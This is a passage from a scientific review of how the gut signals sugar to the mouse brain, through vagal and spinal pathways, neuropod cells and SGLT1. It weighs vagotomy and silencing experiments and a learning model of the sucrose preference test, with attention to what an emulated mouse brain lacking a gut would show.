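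The gut also detects sweeteners. Buchanan and colleagues found that sucralose activated the vagus too, through one half of the sweet receptor, but mostly through different fibres from sucrose. Of the 54 vagal neurons they imaged, 41% responded only to sucrose, 22% responded only to sucralose, and none responded to both. A simulated gut would therefore need at least separate channels for sugar and sweetener, because a single figure for "vagal activity" would not distinguish them.

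Li and colleagues found that the vagal neurons responding to sugar also respond to fat and amino acids, whereas Tan and colleagues had described the circuit as dedicated to glucose. On average, Li and colleagues found less than one neuron per vagal ganglion that responded to sugar or amino acids but not to fat. The fibres involved in sugar preference therefore probably carry a more general signal that nutrients have arrived. An animal would have to use taste, smell or position to connect that signal with sugar water rather than its ordinary food.

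All the glucose solutions that reached the living intestine in these imaging experiments were much stronger than a sucrose preference test would produce. When fully digested, 1–2% sucrose yields roughly 30–60 mM glucose, about a tenth of the 500 mM that Tan and colleagues used. But in a dish, 22 of 47 neuropod cells responded when Buchanan and colleagues applied only 20 mM glucose. The gut may therefore detect the sugar in an ordinary test, although this doesn't show that the signal is strong enough to teach a mouse a preference.

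### Silencing the gut's sensor cells while mice drink

Buchanan and colleagues then tested whether mice use neuropod cells when they choose what to drink. A conventional glass fibre would puncture the intestine, so they built a flexible one, about 0.23 mm thick, and implanted it in the duodenum. Green light through the fibre silenced the neuropod cells in mice bred to carry a light-sensitive protein in those cells.

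Each mouse first spent 24 hours with 300 mM sucrose (about 10%) and 15 mM sucralose, which is similarly sweet. It then took one-hour choice tests, with the bottles' sides swapped each time, until it reliably preferred sucrose. With the green light on, the eight mice with the light-sensitive protein took 58.9% of their intake from the sucrose bottle, compared with 90.8% for littermates without the protein. The mice with the protein drank less sucrose and more sucralose but the same total amount, and their preference returned when the light was off. The light did not change how quickly sucrose left the stomach or how much glucose the mice absorbed.

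These mice had already learned to prefer sucrose, so the experiment shows an effect on using a preference rather than learning one. This is puzzling because mice that chose sucrose by its remembered flavour should have kept doing so for at least a while without the gut signal. They may instead have relied on the signal from each drink, or losing the signal may have quickly reduced the value they placed on sugar's flavour. Either way, an emulation copied from an experienced mouse could lose its preference for sugar over sweetener soon after losing its gut. The experiment compared sucrose only with sucralose, though. The emulation seems less likely to lose its preference for sugar over water, since mice with silenced cNST neurons still preferred glucose to water.

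Researchers disagree about how neuropod cells pass on the signal. Buchanan and colleagues think the messenger is glutamate, a common neurotransmitter. When they blocked glutamate receptors in the duodenum of four mice, the preference for sucrose fell from 82% to 44%. Blocking receptors for the gut hormone cholecystokinin (CCK), which the same cells release, did not reduce the preference. But when Li and colleagues imaged individual vagal neurons, a CCK blocker abolished the response to sugar, and glutamate blockers had no effect.

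Li and colleagues argue that the recordings in the earlier study combined signals from thousands of vagal fibres, and that its one-minute sugar infusions activated many fibres unrelated to sugar preference. This criticism of the nerve recordings is fair, but it does not explain why glutamate blockers changed what the mice drank. Berthoud and colleagues also cite an older experiment in which a CCK blocker failed to prevent preferences conditioned by nutrients in the stomach. The question remains open because the behavioural evidence favours glutamate, whereas the imaging favours CCK. The answer matters much less for a simulation that supplies vagal activity directly than for one that models the intestine cell by cell.

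### Molecule or calorie

Tan and colleagues tested the Duke group's calorie explanation with MDG, a glucose-like molecule that SGLT1 carries but the body cannot burn. Five mice offered MDG and acesulfame K came to strongly prefer MDG. A dose of MDG in the stomach raised neither blood glucose nor insulin, so a rise in either could not explain the preference.

Fructose tests the opposite case because it supplies energy but SGLT1 does not carry it. Eight mice offered fructose and acesulfame K developed no significant preference for fructose, and fewer than 10% of the glucose-responsive vagal neurons responded to it. Berthoud and colleagues report that fructose infused into the stomach also does not condition preferences in C57BL/6 mice, the common laboratory strain that Tan and colleagues used. In rats and FVB/N mice, it conditions weak preferences by an unknown mechanism. So for C57BL/6 mice,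 at least, calories are neither necessary nor sufficient for a learned preference.

They might still strengthen one. *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2018) compared glucose and MDG directly. It came from the laboratory of Ivan de Araujo, who had led the 2008 experiment. Hungry mice licked one of two flavoured drinks each day, alternating between them. Licking one triggered small infusions of glucose into the stomach, and licking the other triggered infusions of MDG. After eight one-hour sessions, the mice had five minutes to choose between the flavours with no infusions.

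With 12% solutions, the share of licks for the glucose-paired flavour rose from 43% before training to 92% after. With 8% solutions it rose from 41% to 67%. A control group that received only water infusions stayed at 46%. The researchers then swapped the pairings for the 12% group, and after six more sessions the mice made 78% of their licks at the flavour newly paired with glucose. They had taken about as much MDG as glucose during the original training, which is some evidence that MDG did not simply make them ill.

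Zhang and colleagues concluded that SGLT1 could not explain the whole effect, because it carries glucose and MDG about equally well, so they looked for another sensor beyond the gut lining. After they surgically rerouted food past the duodenum, mice still chose the glucose-paired flavour 82% of the time, compared with 80% for mice given a sham operation. They also infused glucose or MDG straight into the portal vein, which leads to the liver. Glucose raised dopamine by more than 20% in the upper part of the striatum and by more than 15% in the lower part, while MDG produced no sustained rise. They argued that the body's use of glucose, detected somewhere beyond the gut wall, is the main source of sugar's reward.

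Sclafani and Ackroff (2019), in a commentary on *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing*, accepted that portal glucose contributes but disputed that it is the primary signal. In rats, glucose infused into the duodenum or the next section, the jejunum, conditioned similar flavour preferences. Infusions into the ileum, the last section, conditioned none, although they also raised blood glucose. Raised blood glucose alone is therefore not enough to condition a preference. These results also weaken the evidence from the bypass experiment, because the rerouted sugar still reached the jejunum, where the gut could detect it.

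Sclafani and Ackroff also cite experiments in which glucose infused into the portal vein did not make rats prefer a flavoured saccharin solution, but did make them prefer flavoured chow or flavoured glucose. They infer that portal glucose enhances a signal that must begin in the intestine. Deleting the SGLT1 gene prevents both glucose and MDG from conditioning preferences, which supports this inference.

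Sclafani and Ackroff have another explanation for MDG's weaker effect. The carrier GLUT2 moves glucose out of the intestinal cells towards the blood but does not move MDG, which therefore builds up inside the cells. In earlier work, higher concentrations of infused sugar strengthened preferences for glucose and weakened those for MDG. Part of the gap that Zhang and colleagues found at 12% could therefore come from this buildup rather than from a benefit of metabolising glucose. Sclafani and Ackroff add that the dopamine response to portal glucose might come from GLUT2 acting as a sensor, in which case it would not depend on metabolism.

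Sclafani and Ackroff have the stronger case about where the signal starts. Buchanan and colleagues' experiment also supports them, because using light to silence cells in the duodenum greatly reduced the preference for sucrose even though the mice absorbed glucose normally. But portal glucose may matter more in a sucrose preference test than the flavour experiments suggest. Berthoud and colleagues describe rats that came to prefer a drinking spout on one side of the cage after glucose infusions into the portal vein, and a mouse in a preference test can also use side as a cue to find the sugar bottle.

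Vagal activity doesn't predict learning perfectly either. Galactose and 3-O-methylglucose, two glucose-like molecules, activate vagal neurons much as glucose does, but Berthoud and colleagues report that they condition flavour preferences much less effectively. They suggest that a second glucose sensor may also have to respond, or that these sugars have some inhibiting effect after absorption.

An emulated mouse that rewarded itself for every calorie would wrongly learn to prefer fructose and ignore MDG. A mouse with only a simulated SGLT1 sensor would do better, though it would probably treat glucose and MDG as equals. That error may be small at the 1–2% concentrations used in an ordinary test. Glucose's advantage over MDG was much smaller at 8% than at 12%, and if the trend continues, metabolism may add little at 1–2%. Zhang and colleagues did not test solutions that weak.

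### A day to learn, two minutes to choose

The gut detects sugar much faster than a mouse learns to prefer it. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, vagal neurons typically began to respond 3–6 seconds after glucose entered the intestine. Yet according to Berthoud and colleagues, inexperienced mice with a free choice between equally sweet sugar and sweetener take 24 hours or more to develop a preference. Once they have learned the preference, they show it in less than two minutes.

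Much of the delay probably comes from the difficulty of connecting the signal with the right bottle. Learning is faster when only one bottle is available and it has a distinctive flavour. Berthoud and colleagues describe mice that drank flavoured saccharin solution while a tube delivered 16% glucose to their stomachs. In the first session the mice began to lick faster within ten minutes, and in later sessions they licked faster from the first minute. When they were then offered this flavour and one paired with water, without infusions, they chose the glucose-paired flavour 80% of the time.

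A distinctive flavour may also make the preference less dependent on the gut once the mouse has learned it. Zhang and colleagues' trained mice chose the glucose-paired flavour in tests without glucose, whereas Buchanan and colleagues' mice largely lost their preference for sucrose over sucralose when the gut signal stopped. Mice presumably remember the difference between fruit punch and wild berry more easily than the difference between two sweet, unflavoured liquids.

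An inexperienced mouse can therefore learn from its gut only in the longer sucrose preference tests. To learn this way, an emulated mouse would need a gut signal and synapses that keep changing for at least a simulated day. With fixed synapses, it could show only the preferences it already had.

A laboratory mouse raised on chow and water may never have drunk sucrose before its first test, and an emulation copied from such a mouse's brain would have no memory of what sugar does after swallowing. Its first choices would depend on how the sugar tasted, and the lack of a gut might not affect its preference score until the second day.

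## Mice whose gut nerves have been cut or silenced

In several experiments, animals still learned to prefer sugar for its effects after swallowing when their vagus nerve had been surgically cut (vagotomy). Vagotomy should prevent this learning if the nerve carries the gut's sugar signal to the brain. The results conflict with the Columbia experiments, in which mice with silenced vagal neurons failed to develop a preference for sugar over sweetener. Other routes from gut to brain may explain part of the conflict. Vagotomy also has wider effects, since mice without vagal input from the gut work less hard for food and lose some of their attraction to running and cocaine. A sucrose preference test could easily miss these effects because the mice still choose among foods much as other mice do.

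### Cutting the nerve and silencing it

In the usual operation, a surgeon cuts both trunks of the vagus just below the diaphragm. This disconnects the nerve from the stomach, intestines and liver but not from the heart or lungs. Control animals have sham surgery, in which the surgeon exposes the nerve but leaves it intact. Berthoud and colleagues cite several studies in which animals still learned to prefer a flavour paired with glucose after the vagus was cut this way, or after a related operation that targets the sensory fibres. Anthony Sclafani co-wrote both their review and much of the work it cites on this point.

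Tan and colleagues got a different result with a more selective method. They silenced a genetically defined group of vagal sensory neurons in the nodose ganglia, which contain the cell bodies of the fibres that run from the gut to the brainstem. These mice did not develop the usual preference for glucose over the sweetener acesulfame K. In a separate experiment, glucose in the intestine no longer activated the cNST after they cut the vagus on both sides of the neck.

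The surgeons evidently did cut the nerve properly in at least one of the other studies, which also tested monosodium glutamate by infusing it into the stomach. Vagotomy prevented animals from learning to prefer a flavour paired with glutamate, although they could still learn to prefer one paired with glucose.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Berthoud and colleagues think the surgical results were misleading, and they suggest several reasons. One is that the surgery cuts sensory fibres of every kind, along with the fibres that carry commands from the brain to the gut. Borgmann, Ciglieri and colleagues (2021), in *Gut-brain communication by distinct sensory neurons differently controls feeding and glucose metabolism*, show how varied the sensory fibres are. Stimulating one group of gut-sensing vagal neurons in mice activated brain cells that end meals. Stimulating another group made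 the liver produce more glucose, and the mice did not need that group to regulate their eating.

Vagotomy could therefore weaken both the reward from a solution and the fullness that normally makes an animal stop drinking it, and the two losses might partly cancel out. Berthoud and colleagues make a similar argument about fat. In one experiment, normal mice came to prefer a 7.5% fat emulsion to a 30% one, but vagotomised mice did not. The original researchers concluded that the vagotomised mice lacked a signal from fat in the gut. Berthoud and colleagues point out that the stronger emulsion may have been less filling for the vagotomised mice.

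The surgery may also spare a few important fibres. Only about 4% of the vagal neurons that Tan and colleagues imaged responded to a pulse of glucose, so a few surviving fibres might be enough for learning. This explanation fits the glutamate result poorly, because the surviving fibres would have to include enough that respond to glucose but too few that respond to glutamate.

The cut fibres may also grow back, which doesn't happen when neurons are silenced or killed instead. Regrowth is hard to rule out, but it can't be complete within the first few months, because vagotomy still had large effects in the experiments by Onimus and colleagues described below, which tested mice up to about 12 weeks after surgery.

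Another possibility is that an animal that has lived for weeks without vagal signals from its gut adapts by relying on other signals. Vagal connections in the brainstem can change that quickly. *Neural mechanisms linking Western diet consumption and cognitive impairment* (Hayes, Bashaw and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which rats on a high-fat diet had fewer vagal nerve endings in the nucleus of the solitary tract after 7 days than rats on a low-fat diet, but more after 21 days. These rats had an intact vagus, so the study doesn't show that such changes compensate for a missing nerve.

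Berthoud and colleagues propose an experiment that could help to choose between these explanations. They would infuse glucose into the intestines of vagotomised animals, some soon after surgery and others much later, and check whether it activates the cNST. If it activates the cNST only in the later group, regrowth or adaptation is likely. If it never does, but the animals still learn to prefer the glucose-paired flavour, the signal must be reaching the brain by a route that bypasses those neurons.

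The two sets of experiments also gave the animals different choices. Flavour conditioning tests whether animals prefer glucose in the gut to water, and it gives them two distinctive flavours to remember. Tan and colleagues' test offers a choice between sugar and an equally sweet drink, with no added flavour. A weak signal from the gut might be enough for the first task but not the second.

Berthoud and colleagues raise a related objection to an experiment on fat that used toxins to destroy vagal sensory neurons. Normal mice learned to prefer a flavour paired with a 20% fat infusion to one paired with a 5% infusion, while the treated mice liked both flavours equally. The treated mice might still have preferred either flavour to one paired with water, but the researchers did not offer them that choice. Giving mice with silenced gut nerves the flavour-conditioning test, and vagotomised mice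 the choice between sugar and sweetener, would show how much of the disagreement about sugar comes from using different tests.

The silencing experiments are the better evidence that vagal neurons normally carry the sugar signal, because they affect far fewer fibres than surgery does. The surgical experiments suggest that an animal with a clear flavour cue can learn about glucose without most of the vagus. Both conclusions can be true if the glucose signal has more than one route to the brain.

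### Other routes for sugar signals

One candidate is the common hepatic branch, a small branch of the vagus. Berthoud and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Fernandes and colleagues in which mice pressed a lever to receive sucrose by mouth or directly into the stomach. Infusions into the stomach activated dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area (VTA), a midbrain region that supplies dopamine to the brain's reward circuits. Mice with impaired VTA dopamine neurons pressed the lever less for sucrose. Cutting only the common hepatic branch stopped the infusions from activating the VTA neurons and reduced lever pressing but did not abolish it.

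Despite its name, this branch sends only a small fraction of its fibres to the liver in rats. Most go to the pancreas, the outlet of the stomach and the first part of the small intestine, and some go to the portal vein. The effect of cutting it therefore does not show where the body detected the sugar.

Fernandes and colleagues implied that the hepatic branch might explain the surgical results, since animals in one study had learned normally after a vagotomy that spared it. Berthoud and colleagues disagree, because animals also learned normally after surgeons cut the hepatic branch, either alone or with the rest of the nerve. Mice may still need the branch to work as hard as usual for sugar, even if they don't need it to learn which flavour comes with sugar.

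Sugar can also signal through the spinal cord. Goldstein, McKnight and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothalamic detection of macronutrients via multiple gut-brain pathways*, recorded from AgRP neurons, hypothalamic cells that are highly active in hungry animals and drive them to eat. Infusing nutrients into the gut quiets these neurons. In hungry mice with a severed vagus, fat in the stomach quieted the neurons much less than in sham-operated mice, but glucose quieted them just as much. CCK, a gut hormone that normally quiets the neurons through the vagus, no longer did so, which is good evidence that the surgery had worked.

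Goldstein and colleagues then removed the clusters of nerve cells through which spinal sensory fibres from the abdomen pass. This weakened the effect of glucose infused into the duodenum and eliminated the effect of glucose infused into the ileum. In mice with intact nerves, infusing glucose into the portal vein also quieted the neurons, but infusing fat did not. Blocking SGLT1 and a related sensor in the intestine prevented the response to glucose. The surgery also damages some outgoing fibres, but the researchers think these are unlikely to matter, because cutting the vagus, which also contains outgoing fibres, did not change the response to glucose.

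A vagotomised mouse might learn to prefer sugar through this route. Goldstein and colleagues cite earlier work in which hungry mice came to prefer a flavour or place paired with artificial quieting of AgRP neurons. But they did not test preferences themselves, and activity in AgRP neurons does not match what is known about learning from sugar. Glucose in the ileum quieted the neurons in mice, yet it did not condition flavour preferences in rats. The glucose-like molecule 3-O-methylglucose also quieted them, although it conditions flavour preferences poorly.

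The doses were also large. The main glucose infusions delivered about 170 milligrams in ten minutes, more than five times the sugar a mouse gets from drinking 3 ml of a 1% sucrose solution. Spinal fibres are sparse in the jejunum, where Borgmann and colleagues found spinal endings in only about 10% of villi, the tiny projections that line the small intestine. They found vagal endings in about two-thirds of villi. It is unclear whether the spinal route carries a useful signal at the concentrations in an ordinary sucrose preference test.

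Goldstein and colleagues' results suggest that the brain receives information about fat and sugar through partly separate routes. Otsuki, Ichiki and Terunuma (2026), in *Gut-to-brain interoceptive pathways in emotion-related behaviors*, describe a recent study that also found separate signals for sugar and fat, though these depended on the vagus. The two nutrients in the gut activated different groups of neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and these signals affected preferences for each nutrient. But Li and colleagues had found that the vagal neurons that respond to sugar nearly always respond to fat as well. The brain might tell the nutrients apart by combining this general signal with others, or the vagus might contain more specialised fibres than Li and colleagues detected.

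### Gut cells that teach preference and aversion

Bai, Sivakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Enteroendocrine cell types that drive food reward and aversion*, studied gut signals without using nutrients. They bred mice in which only certain hormone-releasing cells of the intestine had an engineered receptor that let a drug activate them. The mice drank two calorie-free flavoured solutions, one of which contained the drug. When the drug activated cells that make CCK, the mice came to prefer the flavour that accompanied it.

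Vagotomy abolished this learning, but a toxin that destroyed many of the spinal sensory neurons and spared the vagus did not. The drug activated the cells without putting glucose into the intestine or the portal vein, so the vagotomised mice had only the cells' own signals to learn from. In the studies where vagotomised animals still learned from glucose, they may have learned through spinal nerves or their blood.

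The same study adds evidence to the dispute over how gut cells signal to the vagus. A drug that blocks CCK receptors prevented the mice from learning the preference, and Bai and colleagues found little sign that the cells had the usual machinery for releasing glutamate. The drug result gives the case for CCK some of the behavioural support it had lacked. But in the older experiment that Berthoud and colleagues cite, animals still learned about real nutrients when CCK was blocked, so CCK can't be the whole explanation.

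Enterochromaffin cells, another type of gut cell, had the opposite effect. They release serotonin, and some respond to irritants. When Bai and colleagues activated them after mice had drunk sucrose, the mice drank much less sucrose the next time and avoided it in a later choice against water. Destroying spinal neurons partly prevented this aversion, but vagotomy did not. A living mouse could therefore get a low sucrose preference score because it associates the sugar bottle with feeling ill, even if its mood and sense of taste are normal.

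In Bai and colleagues' final choice test, vagotomised mice appeared to prefer sucrose more strongly, but this was largely because they drank little water. Suppose a mouse drinks 0.5 ml of sucrose solution and 1.5 ml of water, for a preference score of 25%. If it drinks the same amount of sucrose solution but only 0.5 ml of water, its score rises to 50%. The score corrects for differences in overall thirst, but not for a change that affects only one bottle.

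### Less effort for food, running and cocaine

The experiments so far concern what an animal learns from nutrients. In *The gut-brain vagal axis governs mesolimbic dopamine dynamics and reward events*, Onimus, Arrivet and colleagues (2026) asked whether the vagus also affects rewards more generally. They cut the nerve below the diaphragm in male mice, let the animals recover for at least three to four weeks, and compared them with sham-operated mice in a long series of tests.

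When the mice could choose among ordinary chow, high-fat pellets and pellets high in both fat and sugar, the two groups had similar preferences and ate similar amounts. Otsuki and colleagues, apparently summarising the same experiments, write that vagotomy reduced food preference, but the groups' preferences did not differ in the original test. The groups also pressed a lever about equally often when each press earned a sucrose pellet.

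The groups differed when the pellets took more presses to earn. When each pellet required five presses, the vagotomised mice pressed less and earned fewer pellets. They also earned fewer when the requirement rose by three presses after every pellet. They were still good at telling the working lever from a dummy one, so they had not forgotten how to get the food.

Other tests used place preference, in which an animal receives a reward in one compartment of a box and later chooses where to spend its time. Vagotomised mice developed a weaker preference than sham-operated mice for a compartment where they had eaten high-fat food, although they had eaten as much of it. They developed no preference for a compartment with a running wheel, although they had run as much as the sham-operated mice. They also developed no significant preference for a compartment where they had received cocaine.

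| Test | Sham-operated / vagotomised mice | Result in vagotomised mice |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice of three foods | 7 / 7 | Normal preferences and intake |
| Sweet, fatty drink for one hour a day | 8 / 8 | Intake rose more slowly and reached a lower level |
| Lever pressing for sucrose pellets | 14 / 14 | Similar at one press per pellet, lower at higher prices |
| Maze with high-fat food in one arm | 11 / 9 | Fewer correct choices |
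| Place preference: high-fat food | 14 / 13 | Weaker |
| Place preference: running wheel | 10 / 11 | Absent |
| Place preference: cocaine | 11 / 10 | No significant preference |
| Place preference: amphetamine, 2 mg/kg | 10 / 11 | Present, as in sham-operated mice |
| Place preference: amphetamine, 1 mg/kg | 10 / 11 | Weaker |

Amphetamine was a partial exception. At the higher dose, both groups came to prefer the compartment where they had received it, and the drug made them equally active. At half that dose, the vagotomised mice had a weaker place preference. Cocaine mainly stops neurons from taking dopamine back up, so its effect depends on how much dopamine they are already releasing. Amphetamine also forces them to release more. Onimus and colleagues suggest that a large enough dose can override the effects of losing the vagus.

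Their recordings support this explanation. In the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, cocaine raised dopamine less in vagotomised mice than in sham-operated mice. The higher dose of amphetamine raised it more slowly in the first ten minutes but to a similar level later. Both drugs had normal effects in the upper part of the striatum. Even without food or drugs, dopamine neurons in the VTA fired less often in vagotomised mice, and less often in rapid bursts. The tissue stored a normal amount of dopamine, which suggests that the neurons could still make it but were less active.

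When mice drank a sweet, fatty solution that they had learned to expect every day, dopamine rose in both sham-operated and vagotomised mice, but only in the sham-operated mice did it begin to rise before the first taste. When the researchers infused the solution directly into the stomach, dopamine rose in the sham-operated mice and did not change in the vagotomised mice, whether or not the mice were hungry. In a separate test of palatable food, outside this daily routine, both groups had similar dopamine responses. Without the vagus, the taste of food could apparently still produce a dopamine response, but food in the stomach could not.

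Some of these behavioural deficits might have causes other than weaker reward. Hayes and colleagues report that destroying the vagal sensory fibres from the gut impairs rats' memory in tasks that depend on the hippocampus. The maze and all the place-preference tests require mice to remember places, so poor memory could account for part of those results. Poor memory is less likely to explain the lever-pressing results, because the vagotomised mice remembered which lever worked and responded normally when food took few presses.

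Digestive problems are also unlikely to explain all of the results. Vagotomy can leave the stomach distended, which might make a mouse less willing to work for food but would not obviously make a running wheel or cocaine less appealing. The surgery also reduced the animals' body fat and slightly lowered their energy use during the day, though their weight, ordinary food intake and general activity were normal. Onimus and colleagues acknowledge that the gut may adapt to the operation in other ways. All the mice were male, and the groups were small, particularly in the free-choice test, which could have missed a modest change in preference.

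Losing vagal input from the gut most likely weakens an animal's motivation for many kinds of reward and affects its easy choices much less. The sucrose preference test is an easy choice, because both bottles are in the cage and drinking from one takes no more work than drinking from the other. A vagotomised mouse, or an emulated mouse without vagal input, might therefore score normally despite a weaker drive to seek sugar, food or anything else. Making the animal press a lever for each drink, and increasing the number of presses required, would be more likely to reveal the problem.

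There is a little evidence of something similar in people. *Prebiotic and Probiotic Modulation of the Microbiota–Gut–Brain Axis in Depression*, a 2023 review, notes that patients who had a complete vagotomy to treat severe obesity reported unexplained fatigue and changes in how pleasant things tasted. They had also had major surgery, so it is hard to say how much losing the nerve contributed.

### Vagotomy and the sucrose preference test

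Siopi, Galerne and colleagues (2023), in *Gut microbiota changes require vagus nerve integrity to promote depressive-like behaviors*, gave vagotomised mice the sucrose preference test itself. They used a standard version, offering 1% sucrose and water for 24 hours and swapping the bottles halfway through. They first subjected donor mice to eight weeks of unpredictable mild stress, such as tilted cages, damp bedding and the smell of predators. They then transferred gut bacteria from these mice, or from unstressed ones, to healthy mice after a week of antibiotics to clear out the recipients' own bacteria.

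Mice given the stressed mice's bacteria took a smaller share of their drink from the sucrose bottle than mice given normal bacteria. They also behaved more like depressed animals in other tests. For instance, they took longer to start eating in an unfamiliar place and stopped struggling sooner when they could not escape. The stressed mice's bacteria had none of these effects in mice that had undergone vagotomy two weeks before the transfer.

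Vagotomy alone did not change the depression-like behaviours that the researchers measured. These mice chose between water and sucrose at the usual concentration, so the result is better evidence about an ordinary mood test than the food choices in Onimus and colleagues' experiment. It also fits the results of Li and colleagues, whose mice with silenced vagal neurons still preferred a weak glucose solution to water. It strengthens the case that missing vagal input alone would not bring an emulated mouse's score down to 50%.

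The vagotomised mice still had their spinal nerves, and sugar still entered their blood, so an emulation with no gut would lack more than these mice did. A small effect of vagotomy alone might also go undetected in groups of about ten mice.

The experiment also shows how a missing nerve could make a sucrose preference score falsely reassuring. The transferred bacteria lowered sucrose preference in mice with an intact vagus, but mice whose vagus had been cut scored normally, even though their gut bacteria also came from stressed animals. An emulated mouse without vagal input would likewise not receive signals about some of the bodily conditions that can lower a living mouse's mood. Its good score might accurately reflect its own mood, but it would be a poor guide to how the original animal would feel in the same circumstances.

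Vagotomy may reduce inflammation itself as well as block signals about it from reaching the brain. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *A key role of the subdiaphragmatic vagus nerve in the depression-like phenotype*, injected mice with a bacterial toxin that causes inflammation. A day later, sham-operated mice spent more time floating motionless in a forced swim test, a common measure of depression-like behaviour, but vagotomised mice did not. The vagotomised mice also had lower blood levels of two inflammatory proteins. The study did not measure sucrose preference, and each group had only ten mice.

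Otsuki and colleagues call the animal evidence on the vagus and depression mixed. In a model of chronic indigestion, vagotomy reduced depression-like behaviour, but in another experiment it abolished the antidepressant-like effect of a beneficial gut bacterium. Electrical stimulation of the vagus helps some people with depression, but Otsuki and colleagues cite one animal study that found an antidepressant-like effect and another that found none in the forced swim test. The nerve carries both helpful and harmful signals, so the effect of cutting it probably depends on what is happening in the gut at the time.

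Stress may also weaken the gut's sugar signal in animals with intact nerves. *Immediate glucose signaling transmitted via the vagus nerve in gut–brain neural communication* (2025) reports that after repeated restraint, mice given glucose directly into the stomach had a smaller immediate response in the left vagus nerve than unstressed mice, although the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). If the effect is real, a stressed mouse that loses interest in sugar may be getting a weaker signal from its gut, as well as responding differently to that signal in its brain.

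## Stressed and hungry mice in the sucrose preference test

Even a mouse with an intact gut and vagus nerve can score low on the sucrose preference test without liking sugar any less. It may not have learned which bottle holds the sugar, or it may be less interested in sugar because it has food in its cage. Verharen, de Jong and colleagues (2023), in *A computational analysis of mouse behavior in the sucrose preference test*, separated some of these causes by recording every lick and fitting a learning model to the mice's choices. Stress lowered sucrose preference in three of their four groups, but only one group, males stressed for four weeks, seemed to value sugar less.

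### Choosing a bottle and staying at it

The researchers first tested 25 unstressed male and female C57BL/6 mice. Each spent 12 hours in a chamber with one bottle of water and one of 1% sucrose. The mice had eaten and drunk freely beforehand but had no food during the test. On average, 90.5% of their licks were at the sucrose bottle, and most mice were within about 7 percentage points of that. The sucrose share rose during the session, which the researchers took as a sign of learning.

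They divided the licks into bouts, counting a new bout after any pause of at least five seconds. A mouse can reach a high score by starting more bouts at the sucrose bottle, by licking more in each of those bouts, or both. Suppose it makes 60 sucrose bouts of 30 licks and 40 water bouts of 10 licks. That is 1,800 sucrose licks and 400 water licks, a preference of 82%. If all its bouts were the same length, its preference would be only 60%. The real mice both started more bouts at the sucrose bottle and licked more in each, and their sucrose bouts were typically one to seven times as long as their water bouts.

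Mice lick 8–10 times a second, so a bout of 30 licks lasts three or four seconds. Vagal neurons take at least about that long to respond to glucose already in the intestine, so sugar swallowed during a short bout has almost no time to prolong it. The extra licks are more likely due to taste or the memory of earlier bouts, and an emulated mouse with a good simulated tongue and no simulated gut might well make them too.

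### A model of how mice learn which bottle to prefer

Verharen and colleagues compared 12 learning models, and one that chose at random, to see which best matched the order of the bouts. In the winning model, a mouse starts by giving both bottles a value of zero. After each bout it revises the value of the bottle it has just drunk from. If S is the value of the sucrose bottle and W the value of the water bottle, the rules are:

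After a sucrose bout: new S = S + α × tanh(licks ÷ 10) × (ρ − S)

After a water bout: new W = W + α × tanh(licks ÷ 10) × (1 − W)

The hedonia parameter, ρ, is the value of sucrose relative to water, which the model sets at 1. The learning rate, α, runs from 0 (the mouse learns nothing) to 1. The tanh function makes longer bouts count for more, up to a limit: a bout of 5 licks has about 46% of the maximum effect, and one of 30 licks has nearly all of it. The mouse then chooses its next bottle with this probability:

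P(sucrose) = e^S ÷ (e^S + e^W)

Typical values in the researchers' simulations are a ρ of 2 and an α of 0.05. For a mouse with these values, a first bout of 30 licks at the sucrose bottle raises S from 0 to about 0.10, and a first bout of 10 licks at the water bottle raises W to about 0.04. The mouse will then choose sucrose 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance. After many bouts, S approaches 2, W approaches 1, and the mouse chooses sucrose 73% of the time. If ρ were 1, it would end up choosing sucrose 50% of the time however well it learned.

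A third parameter, η, changes the value of a bottle the mouse has been ignoring. In most of the mice η was negative, which makes the value fade as if the mouse were forgetting it. A positive η makes the value rise. With an η of −0.2, a sucrose bottle worth 1.5 drops to about 0.69 after the mouse has passed it over three times in a row. Forgetting can strengthen a preference, because a mouse that keeps returning to the sugar forgets the value of the water. If W faded to zero, the mouse in the example would choose sucrose 88% of the time.

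The "hedonia parameter" ρ only compares one bottle with the other, so it doesn't measure pleasure by itself. To check that the model could detect a change in relative value, the researchers tested 16 mice twice, once with bitter quinine in the water. The quinine raised ρ although the sugar solution was the same. The researchers did not use a stronger sugar solution, the more obvious check, because mice in pilot experiments drank so much of it that they then drank more water, possibly out of thirst.

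The model also can't distinguish a mouse that values sugar less from one that chooses more randomly. Another parameter could control how closely choices follow values, but lowering it affected behaviour in much the same way as lowering ρ, so the researchers held it constant. They argue that either change could count as a form of anhedonia. Counting random choice as anhedonia is debatable for a living mouse and seems wrong for an emulated one, whose random choices could come from noise in a badly modelled motor circuit.

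The model likewise combines taste and post-ingestive reward in ρ. It assigns each bout a single value as soon as the bout ends, whether that value came from the tongue or the gut. If swallowed sugar normally adds to the value of the sucrose bottle, an emulated mouse without a gut would have a lower ρ than a living one, and the model would not show why.

Bout length is a simpler measure. Across the 25 mice, the ratio of sucrose bout length to water bout length rose with ρ and was not significantly related to α or η. But the ratio accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in ρ, and Verharen and colleagues found that it can be misleading when it changes because water bouts get longer or shorter.

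### Short tests depend more on learning than on liking

To find out what the test measures, Verharen and colleagues simulated many mice whose parameters varied about as much as those of real mice. Differences in ρ explained 8.3% of the variation in how often the simulated mice chose sucrose in a 2-hour test, and 38.7% in a 12-hour test. In tests shorter than about 183 bouts, the learning rate mattered more than ρ. The third parameter, η, never explained more than 1.1%.

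Even after 800 bouts, the three parameters together explained only about half of the variation. Much of the rest was presumably chance, since bottle choice in the model is probabilistic. These percentages cover the share of bouts but not bout length, so they don't describe the whole preference score. They still suggest that one short test of one mouse reveals little about how much it values sugar.

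Swapping the bottles makes the problem worse. In simulations with a swap every 75 bouts, roughly the number a mouse makes in two hours, ρ never explained more than 9.9% of the variation. In real mice, a single swap halfway through a session disrupted sucrose drinking for up to two hours, although the mice could taste which bottle was sweet. Mice with normal taste evidently rely partly on position, as the sweet-blind mice in the Duke experiments did.

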